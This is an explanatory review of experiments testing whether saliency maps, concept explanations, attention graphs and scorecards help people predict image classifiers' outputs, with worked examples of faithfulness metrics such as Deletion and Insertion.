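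How useful the maps look overall depends heavily on the share of photographs that the classifier gets wrong. With two thirds of them misclassified, agreement rose by 8 points. If the classifier had been right 80% of the time, the same effects would have almost cancelled out, raising agreement by less than half a point, and above about 82% the maps would have lowered it. The maps could therefore help someone inspecting known errors without helping someone monitoring a good classifier.

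The theory can also explain why maps lowered accuracy in Shen and Huang's experiment. Participants already knew that the classifier was wrong, so a map could not help by correcting misplaced trust in it. They were right about 84% of the lookalikes without a map, so an unclear map was more likely to lower their accuracy than to raise it.

For individual photographs, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the actual rate of agreement. Much of this correlation comes from the starting beliefs, which the theory takes from data and doesn't predict. But adding the map significantly improved the predictions over the starting beliefs alone, and the similarity measure above worked better than a pixel-by-pixel difference.

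The theory describes how people interpret a single map, so it leaves out what they learn from a series. If people would circle the whole animal for both "kit fox" and "red fox", every map is equally similar to both drawings, and the formula predicts no shift. That is plausible for a single fox. The formula would also predict no shift for a husky in snow if people circled the dog for both "husky" and "wolf", but people in the 2022 experiment learned from several maps that snow meant "wolf". To account for such learning, the theory would have to let the drawings change as people gain experience.

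### How people read heatmaps and colours

The theory assumes that people can compare a map with the region they have in mind. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) studied this comparison directly in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, without asking anyone to predict a classifier. Ninety people, 30 per format, saw Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or masks that show only the regions above a threshold. In each of 60 trials, they saw nine versions of one map with different display settings and selected those that captured an outlined object well.

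People accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the map extended beyond the object, but 2.4 when it covered only part of the object. They also accepted fewer versions when the highlighted areas were scattered. As the overlap between map and object improved, acceptance rose almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks, probably because people could discount the fainter regions.

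This tolerance could keep viewers from noticing a decision rule. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a map covers a beagle reasonably well, so the viewer expects the classifier to answer "beagle", but it answers "grass". Viewers could similarly mistake a coarse map that covers both a husky and the snow under it for a map of the husky, even if the classifier relies on the snow.

The map's colours seem to affect how hard the task feels more than how accurate people are. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) present a model called CUE, which divides understanding into perceiving the display, comprehending what it depicts, and interpreting what it implies about the classifier. To test the model, they asked 455 people to judge from heatmaps whether a classifier's predictions were correct. The heatmaps used three colour scales: blue-white-red, a softer blue-to-red scale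 called Coolwarm, and Cividis, designed for people with colour-vision deficiencies.

Accuracy was 51.4%, barely above guessing. People accepted 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones, almost the same rates as with the Grad-CAM maps in *HIVE*. Labarta and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between the colour scales, but the tests they tabulate compare people with and without visual impairments within each scale. Everyone was so close to chance that a better scale could hardly have shown an advantage.

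The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, most of them colour-blind, were as accurate as the others but less confident, and they said the task took more effort. The gaps in confidence and effort were widest with the Coolwarm colour scale, and they were wider with Cividis, which was supposed to narrow them, than with blue-white-red.

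## Whether computed scores of map quality predict what people learn

Computed scores of map quality have so far predicted poorly what people learn, though this may be partly because of how the scores estimate faithfulness. Researchers who compare attribution methods mostly rely on such scores. Computing them requires no participants, whereas testing one attribution method on one image set in 2022 took 30 people and about $50. If the scores predicted what people learn, experiments with participants would be largely unnecessary.

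### Deletion and Insertion, step by step

The two best-known faithfulness scores come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. Deletion removes the pixels of a photograph in the order of importance given by the map, most important first, and records the probability of the predicted category after each step. If the map is right, the probability should collapse early. Insertion works the other way round. It starts from an image with the detail taken out, restores the most important pixels first, and records how fast the probability rises. Both scores are the area under the resulting curve. With recorded probabilities $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$, the area is

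$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{h_0}{2} + h_1 + \dots + h_{n-1} + \frac{h_n}{2}\right).$$

Suppose a photograph has four equal parts: snow on the left, snow on the right, the animal and the sky. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 as long as any snow is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. One map ranks the left snow first, then the right snow, the animal and the sky. Deletion blacks them out in that order and records 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the area is (0.45 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.40. Insertion starts from a blank image and records 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives 0.80. Here are the scores for this map and two others:

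| Order of importance in the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, snow, animal, sky | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Snow, animal, snow, sky | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Animal, sky, snow, snow | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The third map highlights the animal, as a person might, and gets the worst scores, which is correct because this classifier ignores the animal. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted scores to reflect what the classifier uses. Researchers often scored maps by whether the highlighted area fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. That test penalises a map for highlighting the road even when the classifier recognises cars by the road.

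The first two maps get the same Insertion score, although only one ranks all the snow above the animal. Both scores also depend only on the order of the pixels, so a map with a vivid patch over the snow gets the same scores as an almost uniform map that ranks the pixels in the same order. A person would probably notice the snow only in the map with the vivid patch.

Whoever computes these scores must also choose what replaces a removed pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant value for Deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For Insertion they start from a blurred copy of the photograph, because the classifier might mistake an oval region restored on a plain canvas for a balloon. Colin and colleagues mention the objection that a replacement value favours attribution methods that use the same value internally. For instance, occlusion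 with a black patch already measures how the classifier responds when part of the picture turns black. Colin and colleagues also describe ROAR, which retrains the classifier after each round of removals because photographs with many pixels removed are unlike those it saw in training. However, the retrained classifier is no longer the one the map was meant to explain.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps tend to score better on Deletion, while more spread-out maps tend to score better on Insertion because the extra area includes secondary information that helps the classifier. Choosing a score therefore partly means choosing between fine and coarse maps, and in the 2022 experiment, which kind helped people more seemed to depend on the pictures.

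Scores for a single method can also vary a lot with the set-up. Petsiuk and colleagues report Insertion scores of 0.66 for Occlusion and 0.68 for Grad-CAM on one network. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), Occlusion scores worse on Insertion than a random baseline in three of four tests, by as much as 0.15 to 0.23. The same paper notes that the first few steps largely determine both scores. Occlusion was second only to Grad-CAM at teaching people the snow rule, which a score below random would not have predicted.

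### Faithfulness and Utility in the 2022 experiment

Colin and colleagues compared each method's Utility score on each image set with its faithfulness, measured as 1 − Deletion so that higher is better. The relation was weak and, if anything, negative. On the wolves and the leaves, the methods that helped people least had some of the best faithfulness scores. Insertion and μFidelity predicted Utility no better. μFidelity measures whether hiding random groups of pixels lowers the classifier's score most for the groups that the map marks as important. Biessmann and Refiano likewise reported in 2021 that quality metrics involving people were uncorrelated with those computed without them.

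Colin and colleagues also suggest that focusing too heavily on faithfulness reduces usefulness. This seems too strong. They compared six methods that differ in many ways at once, and only two of the image sets had Utility differences worth explaining. Since Deletion gives sharp maps better scores, the negative relation may partly reflect the wolf result, where the fine-grained methods did worse than the coarse ones. The relation doesn't show that making a given map more faithful would make it less useful.

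The comparison better supports a more modest conclusion, that a good Deletion score doesn't guarantee a useful map. The maps for the fox images were about as faithful as those for the other image sets, yet they didn't help participants. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the classifier, which knows a thousand categories, gives a photograph 60% for "red fox", 30% for "kit fox" and 10% for everything else. With the animal blacked out, these might become 2%, 1% and 97%. The probability of "red fox" falls sharply, so a map that highlights the whole animal gets an excellent Deletion score. But "red fox" is still twice as likely as "kit fox", and participants only had to predict which of the two the classifier would choose.

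Elisha and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, arguing that existing scores mostly neglect why the classifier chose one category rather than another. They propose four new faithfulness scores to address both this gap and the neglect of the difference between broad and narrow categories. A score that measured how well a map explains the choice of red fox over kit fox should at least penalise the map in this example. Only an experiment with participants can show whether it would also identify the maps people learn from.

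### File size as a measure of complexity

A map can be faithful and still be too complicated to understand. To test this second explanation, Colin and colleagues measured a map's visual complexity by its size as a JPEG file, since simple pictures compress well. They used file size in place of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the image, because no procedure can compute that length in general.

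On the wolves, simpler maps correlated strongly with higher Utility. On the leaves the result was inconclusive, and on the foxes the maps didn't help people, so there was no benefit to explain. Colin and colleagues judge the link between complexity and Utility too weak to account for the failure on the foxes, because the fox maps were no more complex than the others.

Even the wolf result may have little to do with complexity itself. A Grad-CAM map is a few soft blobs and compresses to a small file, while a speckled Saliency map compresses badly. File size therefore largely measures coarseness, and a coarse map was enough to highlight the snow. A blank map would have the smallest file but teach people nothing, so low complexity can help only if the map also contains the right information.

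### Where the classifier looks and what it uses there

Colin and colleagues think the real problem is that a saliency map shows where to look but not what matters there. If a map highlights an animal's ears, it doesn't show whether the classifier is responding to a pointed tip or a broad base. This matters little when the highlighted regions of the two categories look obviously different, as snow and grass do. When the regions look alike, as the ears of two kinds of fox do, the viewer learns where the difference is but still can't see it.

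To test this, they cut out patches at the places each map marked as most important and compared the patches from the two categories using LPIPS. This measure passes two images through a trained network and computes how much the network's internal responses differ. It agrees well with human judgements of similarity. The table gives 1 − LPIPS, so a higher number means the highlighted regions look more alike. An asterisk marks the methods that helped people significantly.

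| Method | Husky vs. Wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.304 | 0.334* | 0.378 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.411* | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285* | 0.286* | 0.384 |
| Occlusion | 0.282* | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.241* | 0.312 | 0.380 |

Colin and colleagues' results don't fit a strict version of their suggestion that maps may stop being useful above some threshold of similarity. Every fox score is at least 0.378, but Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves, higher than any method on the foxes, and still helped people significantly. Any threshold low enough to rule out the foxes would therefore rule out this case too. Low similarity didn't guarantee success either, since only five of the ten scores below 0.378 belong to methods that significantly beat the baseline.

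Similarity and Utility may still be loosely related. Their correlation across all 18 scores is about −0.75, but most of it comes from differences between the three image sets, which also differ in many other respects. Within the leaf set the correlation is about −0.62, but it disappears without Gradient × Input. Within the fox set, where no method helped, it is about −0.31.

On the wolf pictures, the correlation is about −0.97, and leaving out Grad-CAM hardly changes it. This is the best evidence for the similarity measure, but it can be explained without distinguishing where a map points from what it shows there. A map that highlights the background yields patches of snow for one category and grass for the other, which look different, while a map that strays onto the animals yields grey fur for both. So on these pictures, a low similarity score may only mean that the map highlighted the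 right place.

The leaf results also fit poorly with the strong form of the argument. Colin and colleagues chose two plant families that people couldn't separate by leaf shape, so participants had to use details such as the veins or the margin. The maps didn't show what to look for in a vein. Three methods still helped, presumably because people could see the leaf itself and compare the highlighted details across examples. It is more convincing to argue that viewers have to work out the "what" alone, and that this gets harder the more alike the two categories look. That remains a plausible explanation for the fox results, though not the only one.

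### Three methods compared by ratings, task performance and computed scores

In a 2025 online experiment, graduates in information and communication technology used maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME to judge a classifier. LIME, the method used for the 2016 wolf and husky explanations, divides a photograph into segments, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to see which segments raise the classifier's output.

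Each person saw one kind of map and worked through 12 ImageNet categories. For each category, they looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated how often the classifier was right. They then said which of six further photographs the classifier would label correctly. This is close to forward simulation, though people predicted whether the classifier would be right, not which category it would choose. The results cover 166 people.

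| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the accuracy estimates (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong answers about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

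People with Grad-CAM maps estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, and made significantly fewer errors about single photographs than people with LIME. Ratings of satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so they would not have revealed the difference. Guided Backpropagation, however, came first on four of the seven computed scores. It may also deserve first place on a fifth, sparseness, because the researchers counted a low value as good, whereas the usual measure is a Gini index, which is high when a few pixels have most of the importance.

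Deletion and Insertion estimate the same property but ranked different methods first. Guided Backpropagation, which draws thin edges, had by far the best Deletion score, while Grad-CAM, which draws blobs, had the best Insertion score. *Making Sense of Dependence* would lead us to expect this pattern from a sharp map and a spread-out one. A researcher who computed only one of the two scores could have recommended either method, depending on which score they chose.

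The differences in task performance were small, and everyone did rather badly, given that guessing produces a 50% error rate on the photographs. The study had no group without maps, so Grad-CAM may have helped people or only hindered them less than the other methods did. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage may also come from how the researchers displayed the maps. They laid Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph and LIME maps over a faint one, and showed Guided Backpropagation maps with no photograph underneath. Every group also saw the original photograph above the map.

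The researchers also checked whether the scores predicted differences in performance between categories within each group. Better Deletion scores went with more accurate estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, but not for Grad-CAM. For Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, estimates were more accurate when a larger share of the map fell inside the object's box. In several other cases, including Insertion scores for LIME, better scores went with less accurate estimates.

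These relations are all uncertain because each is based on only 12 categories. The statistical model accounted for differences between people but apparently not for other differences between categories, which makes chance patterns more likely to look significant. Deletion scores also depend on the classifier's confidence before any pixels are removed. A category that is hard to classify may therefore get a low Deletion score regardless of the map, and its difficulty could also affect how well people estimate the classifier's accuracy.

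### Heatmaps that are wrong by a known amount

A weakness of all these comparisons is that nobody knows how faithful the maps were. If Deletion fails to predict learning, either faithfulness matters little to learners or Deletion measures it badly. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the classifier, so they knew its rule and could choose exactly how wrong each heatmap was.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw curves of 200 points. Each curve was a random walk with one added feature 30 points long, a peak for category A or a valley for category B. The random walk produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly find the added one without the heatmap. The feature's position was random and unrelated to the category, so the heatmap alone did not give away the answer, and people had to look at the curve under the highlight.

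Baer and colleagues showed one group heatmaps centred on the true feature. For the other three groups, they shifted the highlight sideways until it overlapped the feature by 85, 70 or 55%. The colours, smoothness and added noise stayed the same, so people couldn't tell from a heatmap's general appearance that it was wrong. Each person predicted the category of 20 training curves with feedback and 20 test curves without it, and could see the heatmap throughout.

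| Overlap with the true feature | People | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation | People who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Less faithful heatmaps reduced accuracy, which was 14.6 points lower with 70% overlap than with perfect heatmaps and 16.5 points lower with 55% overlap. Accuracy differed little between 70% and 55% overlap, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

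Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100%, which is reasonable, though four levels are too few to distinguish a sharp threshold from a steep slope. The early collapse may be due to the shape of the feature. The left half of a peak and the right half of a valley are both rising lines, so once the highlight has shifted far enough, the part of the curve under it may no longer show whether the feature is a peak or a valley.

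Of the four groups, only the one with perfect heatmaps rose reliably above chance during the 20 training trials. But the 85% group scored 62.5% in the test, well above chance. The training figure is a running average over all trials so far, so a person's early guesses keep pulling it down, and for slow learners it will show the start of learning too late.

With perfect heatmaps, 23 people got at least 80% of the test right, but with 70% or 55% overlap nobody scored above 75%. Less accurate heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who found the rule, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly. The experiment also bears on the argument about where and what, because a perfect heatmap showed exactly where the feature was but left people to discover for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered. Fewer than half of them used that information well, although a peak and a valley are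 easy to tell apart once someone knows to look for them.

### People who predict well and describe the wrong rule

After the test, Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 accurate predictors with perfect heatmaps, 12 described the peaks or valleys, 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. Luck can't explain the accuracy of the 11 who didn't describe the peaks or valleys. A guesser has about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 right, so we would expect fewer than one accurate predictor among 51 guessers.

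Some participants may have learned to recognise a shape under the highlight without being able to name it. Others may have had the right idea but worded it in a way that didn't match the coding scheme. For example, the scheme counted answers about the curve's trend as wrong, but a person who wrote "it goes up" may have been looking at one side of a peak. Twenty-three people across the four groups described only the heatmap, not the curve beneath it, which suggests that they hadn't understood what the colours were for.

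Conversely, 17 people in the 85% group named the right rule, but only 8 of them reached 80% accuracy. When the highlight is slightly off, a person can know that peaks matter and still pick the wrong bump. For someone checking a classifier, being able to describe the rule may be more useful than being able to predict the classifier's answers, because an engineer who can predict the wolf classifier's answers but can't name snow as the cue doesn't know which photographs to add to the training set.

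People's own impressions were a poor guide to either. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, where accuracy was close to guessing, 40% and 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heatmaps. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect, and mostly hardly at all otherwise. This is a reason for caution about automated scores that imitate human opinion, such as the one in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, 2026), which predicts which explanations people prefer. Such a score could save researchers a survey, but if preferences are as weakly related to understanding as these ratings were, it won't identify which maps people learn from.

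### From curves to photographs

Baer and colleagues assigned people to heatmaps at random and changed only the position of the highlight, so they can conclude that the drop in correctness caused the drop in accuracy. The 2022 comparison of six methods can't support a causal claim. It is much less clear that Baer and colleagues' numbers apply to photographs.

How much overlap people need probably depends on the size of the feature. If a Grad-CAM highlight over a field of snow shifts sideways by a third of its width, most of it still covers snow, and a viewer would probably draw the same conclusion. The same shift on a leaf could move the highlight from one vein to the next. The curves were also designed to be full of decoys, whereas sky next to a patch of snow doesn't look like more snow. People may tolerate heatmaps with far less than 70% overlap when the feature is large and familiar, but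 may need more than 85% when it is small.

People also bring prior knowledge to photographs, which they could not do with the curves. Someone who expects the classifier to rely on the animal may explain away a good map that highlights something else. Real attribution methods make mistakes other than a sideways shift, such as scattering importance over irrelevant pixels or leaving out part of what the classifier uses.

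Deletion scores also can't be converted into a percentage of overlap, so nobody can tell whether Grad-CAM's maps of a given classifier meet the threshold. Every participant saw some heatmap, so it is unclear whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just failed to help. An image version of the experiment could test both this and the effect of feature size. Researchers could train a classifier on pictures with a planted cue, large in one set and small in another, shift the highlight by known amounts, and include a group that sees no maps.

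## Comparisons of heatmaps with explanations that carry more information

Colin and colleagues thought heatmaps failed on the foxes because they leave out information. A highlighted ear, for example, doesn't show which feature of the ear matters. If so, people should predict a classifier's outputs better when an explanation supplies the missing information. Researchers have tried adding pictures of the features, combinations of image regions that are enough to produce an output, and a rule for adding up the evidence. Some of these additions helped a great deal, but none has helped with the foxes, and only one experiment compared how long people took.

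### How CRAFT finds concepts

CRAFT, the method that Fel and colleagues tested with the 2022 procedure, explains a category with "concepts", which are groups of image patches that produce similar activity inside the classifier. For "chain saw", one classifier's concepts looked like the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. CRAFT supplies only the patches, so the viewer has to work out what those in each group have in common.

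To find the concepts, CRAFT collects images that the classifier assigns to the category, rightly or wrongly, and cuts crops from them. It passes each crop through the network and records how strongly the detectors in a late layer respond. These responses form a table $A$ with one row per crop. CRAFT then looks for two smaller tables that approximately reproduce it:

$$A \approx U W^{\mathsf T}, \qquad U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0.$$

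Each column of $W$ is a concept, meaning a typical pattern of responses, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. This technique is called non-negative matrix factorization.

Suppose a network has three detectors, and three crops produce the responses (4, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (4, 3, 3). Two concepts can reproduce them all: "snow", with the pattern (2, 1, 0), and "fur", with the pattern (0, 1, 3). The first crop contains two units of snow, the second contains one unit of fur, and the third contains two units of snow and one of fur. Since the amounts can't be negative, each crop's responses are built by adding concept patterns together. If the crops for a concept look like a mixture, CRAFT can repeat the process in an earlier layer to split the concept.

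A concept that people recognise may still be irrelevant to the classifier. CRAFT therefore multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and records how much the category's score $Y$ varies. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index, the share of this variation that remains on average when all the other multipliers $M_{\sim i}$ are held fixed:

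$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

If the third crop's "wolf" score is the fur multiplier plus three times the snow multiplier, snow has an importance of 9/10 and fur has an importance of 1/10.

Finally, CRAFT applies an attribution method such as Grad-CAM to the amount of a concept instead of the category's score. This produces a heatmap for each concept, so a person can see what a concept looks like and where it occurs in a photograph. In one example, a classifier labels an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap highlights part of the picture, whereas CRAFT links the ground to patches of dirt and the spacesuit to patches of ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

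Fel and colleagues tested in a separate experiment whether the patches form recognisable groups. People saw five patches from one category, four of which shared a concept, and had to pick the odd one out. The 36 participants who worked in machine learning were right 70% of the time and the 37 others 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The concepts were therefore fairly coherent, but people still chose wrongly in about a third of the trials.

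### CRAFT's scores beside those of heatmaps

The main experiment also included ACE, an older method that cuts images into segments and groups those with similar responses, and a version of CRAFT without the concept heatmaps. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the Utility score in brackets.

| Explanation | Husky vs. Wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
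| Best heatmap method on each set | 82.5 (1.34) | 85.0 (1.13) | 60.0 (1.00) |
| ACE | 71.0 (1.15) | 78.6 (1.05) | 47.0 (0.78) |
| CRAFT, patches only | 84.8 (1.38) | 84.6 (1.12) | 52.8 (0.88) |
| CRAFT, patches and heatmaps | 94.5 (1.53) | 86.1 (1.15) | 52.2 (0.87) |

On the wolves, the full version of CRAFT closed 86% of the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy, compared with 54% for Grad-CAM. The patches alone did about as well as Grad-CAM, so most of the advantage appeared only when people had both the patches and their locations. The groups that used the two versions of CRAFT had 22 and 32 members, so the 10-point difference between them could partly be chance.

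People also learned from few examples with CRAFT. After five training images, those with the full version predicted 90.6% of the outputs correctly, more than the Grad-CAM group managed in any session. However, the concept patches come from other photographs, so these participants had seen pieces of more than five images. Some of the benefit may come from seeing more snow and fur rather than from anything CRAFT revealed about the classifier. A group that saw random crops from the same photographs would help to settle this.

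On the leaves, CRAFT scored only one point higher than SmoothGrad, which is far too little to show that concepts help more than heatmaps. The comparison could also be slightly biased in either direction, because Fel and colleagues recruited new people only for the concept explanations and reused the 2022 scores for everything else. When Geng and colleagues recruited a new baseline group for the wolves, it scored almost 7 points higher than the old one. A shift of that size could easily erase CRAFT's lead on the leaves but would not erase its lead on the wolves.

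People with CRAFT did worse on the foxes than people with no explanation, even though CRAFT shows what matters to the classifier. This weakens the argument that heatmaps fail because they show where to look but not what matters there. CRAFT's largest gain came on the wolves, a task that many people could already do knowing only where to look. These results make it more plausible that the classifier's mistakes on the foxes follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples.

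The way CRAFT collects its patches may also have contributed. The fox classifier is normally accurate, so most images it labels "red fox" do show red foxes, and the concepts will mainly describe typical red foxes. Someone who learns from them what a red fox looks like will name the animal correctly, which matches the classifier's answer on only half of the test pictures. The concept groups scored close to that, between 47% and 53%.

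In his thesis, Fel considers changing the classifier instead. He trains networks to base their outputs on the regions that people consider important, and reports that this also makes them more accurate. If the rule behind the fox errors is too unlike human reasoning for people to learn, this training would address the cause, but it wouldn't help anyone who has to understand an existing classifier.

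Concepts can also help people with the visual task itself. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), an Oregon State University team's review of its own work, describes a method that condenses a network into a few visual features. When people were shown these features, their accuracy at distinguishing similar species of gull rose from 56% to 72%. The features did not improve accuracy with four kinds of breast cancer cell, because people without help soon did almost as well as the network. People were not asked to predict the network's mistakes in either test.

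It is unknown how much time people need with CRAFT. Fel and colleagues give only the same rough session length as the 2022 paper and do not compare the methods on time.

### Which combinations of patches are enough

A heatmap gives each region one value, so it can't show that either of two regions would be enough. Suppose a classifier recognises a goldfinch if a picture shows the head and the wing, or the breast and the tail. A heatmap might highlight all four parts equally. A viewer would then expect the same output for a picture showing only the head and wing and one showing only the head and tail, but the classifier recognises a goldfinch only in the first.

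Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, display such combinations in a structured attention graph. They divide a photograph into 49 patches and search for small sets of patches that preserve the classifier's confidence when everything else is hidden. If $f(x)$ is its confidence in the original category for the whole photograph, a set $N$ qualifies when

$$f(N) \ge 0.9\,f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(n) < 0.9\,f(x)\ \text{for every smaller set } n \subset N.$$

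Checking every combination would take too long, so the search starts from the patches that a heatmap ranks highest, adds one patch at a time, and keeps only the most promising sets at each step. The graph has three of these sets at the top, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each set leads down to versions of it with one patch removed, shown with the classifier's confidence for each version. If confidence drops from 90% to 30% when the wing patch is removed, the viewer can see that the wing is essential to that combination. The graph stops branching once confidence falls below 40%.

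For about 80% of the ImageNet photographs tested, the search found a sufficient set of at most ten patches, or a fifth of the picture. About 30% had more than one such set when two sets were allowed to overlap by one patch. For these photographs, a single heatmap probably leaves out something a viewer needs to know.

Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on 60 engineering students, divided into three groups. One group saw the graphs, one saw Grad-CAM maps, and one saw maps from I-GOS, which looks for a small region whose removal lowers the classifier's score as much as possible. For each of ten photographs, students saw two versions with different parts hidden and predicted which version the classifier would more confidently assign to the original category. They answered first without an explanation and then with one.

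Students with the graphs answered 8.6 of the ten questions correctly on average, compared with 5.4 for students with I-GOS heatmaps and 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5. Students with the graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, whereas students with either kind of heatmap were almost equally confident in both cases.

The difference is large because the graph closely matches the question. The graph lists the classifier's confidence for various combinations of patches, and the students could look at it while comparing two other combinations from the same photograph. They could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the test used photographs with several sufficient combinations, where a heatmap should do worst.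 The experiment shows that people can use the graphs to predict the effect of hiding parts of a photograph, but it did not test whether they learned a rule they could apply to a new photograph.

### Reading time and accuracy with the graphs

The students took about 70% longer with the graphs than with heatmaps, while heatmaps did not change their time compared with no explanation. An earlier version of the graphs took 140% more time than no explanation and, according to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, did not improve people's answers. For a question that takes 20 seconds without an explanation, these figures work out as follows:

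| Explanation | Illustrative time | Reported effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 s | |
| Heatmap | 20 s | no significant change |
| Earlier graph | 48 s | no improvement |
| Final graph | 34 s | large improvement |

These results are direct evidence that reading time alone is a poor guide to understanding. People spent less time with the heatmaps than with either version of the graph, but the heatmaps left them close to guessing. Only the final version of the graph is credited with helping them.

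The earlier version failed because people spent much of their time matching the hidden parts of the question to the patches in the graph. The researchers added highlighting to do this for them. It cut response times by 30%, from 48 to 34 seconds in the table, and raised accuracy from 66% to 86%. The slower readers had spent the extra time searching the display rather than thinking more deeply about the classifier.

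The earlier version may have given some benefit. The 66% is higher than the 57% average reported for people without an explanation. Shitole and colleagues also tested a graph without highlighting on part of a further group of 40 people, who did significantly better than those with either kind of heatmap. The earlier version may have differed in other ways, or its gain may have been too small to detect. Either way, highlighting made people faster and more accurate with the same information about the classifier.

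When people saw only the three sufficient sets, and not the versions with patches removed, they answered faster than with the full graph but got significantly fewer questions right. So part of the extra 70% does seem to be time spent on useful information.

The finding that heatmaps took no extra time doesn't show that they are quick to understand. Students had already answered each question once, so familiarity may have saved them about as much time as they spent reading the heatmap. They may also have ignored the heatmap, which would explain why their accuracy stayed near 50%. The 70% difference between the graph and heatmap groups is more reliable, because familiarity should have affected both groups equally.

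An explanation with more information can also be quick to read if its form is familiar, as faces are to most people. In the brief-exposure experiment in *SketchXplain*, people who had more than 33.3 milliseconds to look identified more of the relevant facial cues from the new sketches than from heatmaps or any other kind of picture except the full photograph. The borders of moles are much less familiar to most people, and when ten people without medical training used such sketches to assess photographs of moles, one remarked that the lines took longer to understand than a simple outline.

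### A classifier's rule written as points

Tredowicz and colleagues come closest to giving people the decision rule itself. Their method, AtomEx, approximates a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of interacting patches. It first learns which patches to group into recurring parts, such as a beagle's ears, and then fits a scorecard to the classifier's answers. If part $k$ covers a share $a_k$ of the picture, the scorecard's answer is "yes" when

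$$\sum_k p_k\,[a_k > m_k] \ge T,$$

where $p_k$ is the number of points for the part, $m_k$ the share it must exceed, and $T$ the total required. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The beagle scorecard requires 6 points. The top of the head is worth 5, and the paws, muzzle, ears and back are worth 2 each. A picture must therefore contain the top of the head and any other part, or at least three of the others. One photograph of a beagle scores 11 points, while a black dog scores 4, for its ears and back. Like a structured attention graph, the scorecard can show that different combinations of parts are sufficient, but it applies to every photograph instead of just one.

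The 30 volunteers in the scorecard experiment matched the classifiers' answers on 60.4% of new photographs overall. They did best on the beagle classifier (65.0%), followed by the school bus (59.6%) and the prairie chicken (56.7%), but these differences were not significant. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their confidence at 2.67 and the ease of working out how a classifier decides at 2.50. People who gave higher ratings were not significantly more accurate.

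The scorecards' own mistakes explain little of this poor result. The volunteers were still right only 65.4% of the time if we mark their answers against the scorecards instead of the classifiers. The size thresholds probably made the scorecards hard to apply. A beagle's muzzle counts only if it covers more than about 4.8% of the picture, and the black dog's back only just qualified at 1.28%. Such percentages are hard to judge by eye, and the volunteers apparently saw the test photographs without the coloured parts.

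| Type of photograph | Classifier's answer | Volunteers who matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Target category | yes | 79.3% |
| Lookalike that the classifier accepts | yes | 63.3% |
| Lookalike that only the scorecard accepts | no | 30.0% |
| Lookalike that both reject | no | 53.3% |
| Other object of the same kind | no | 45.6% |

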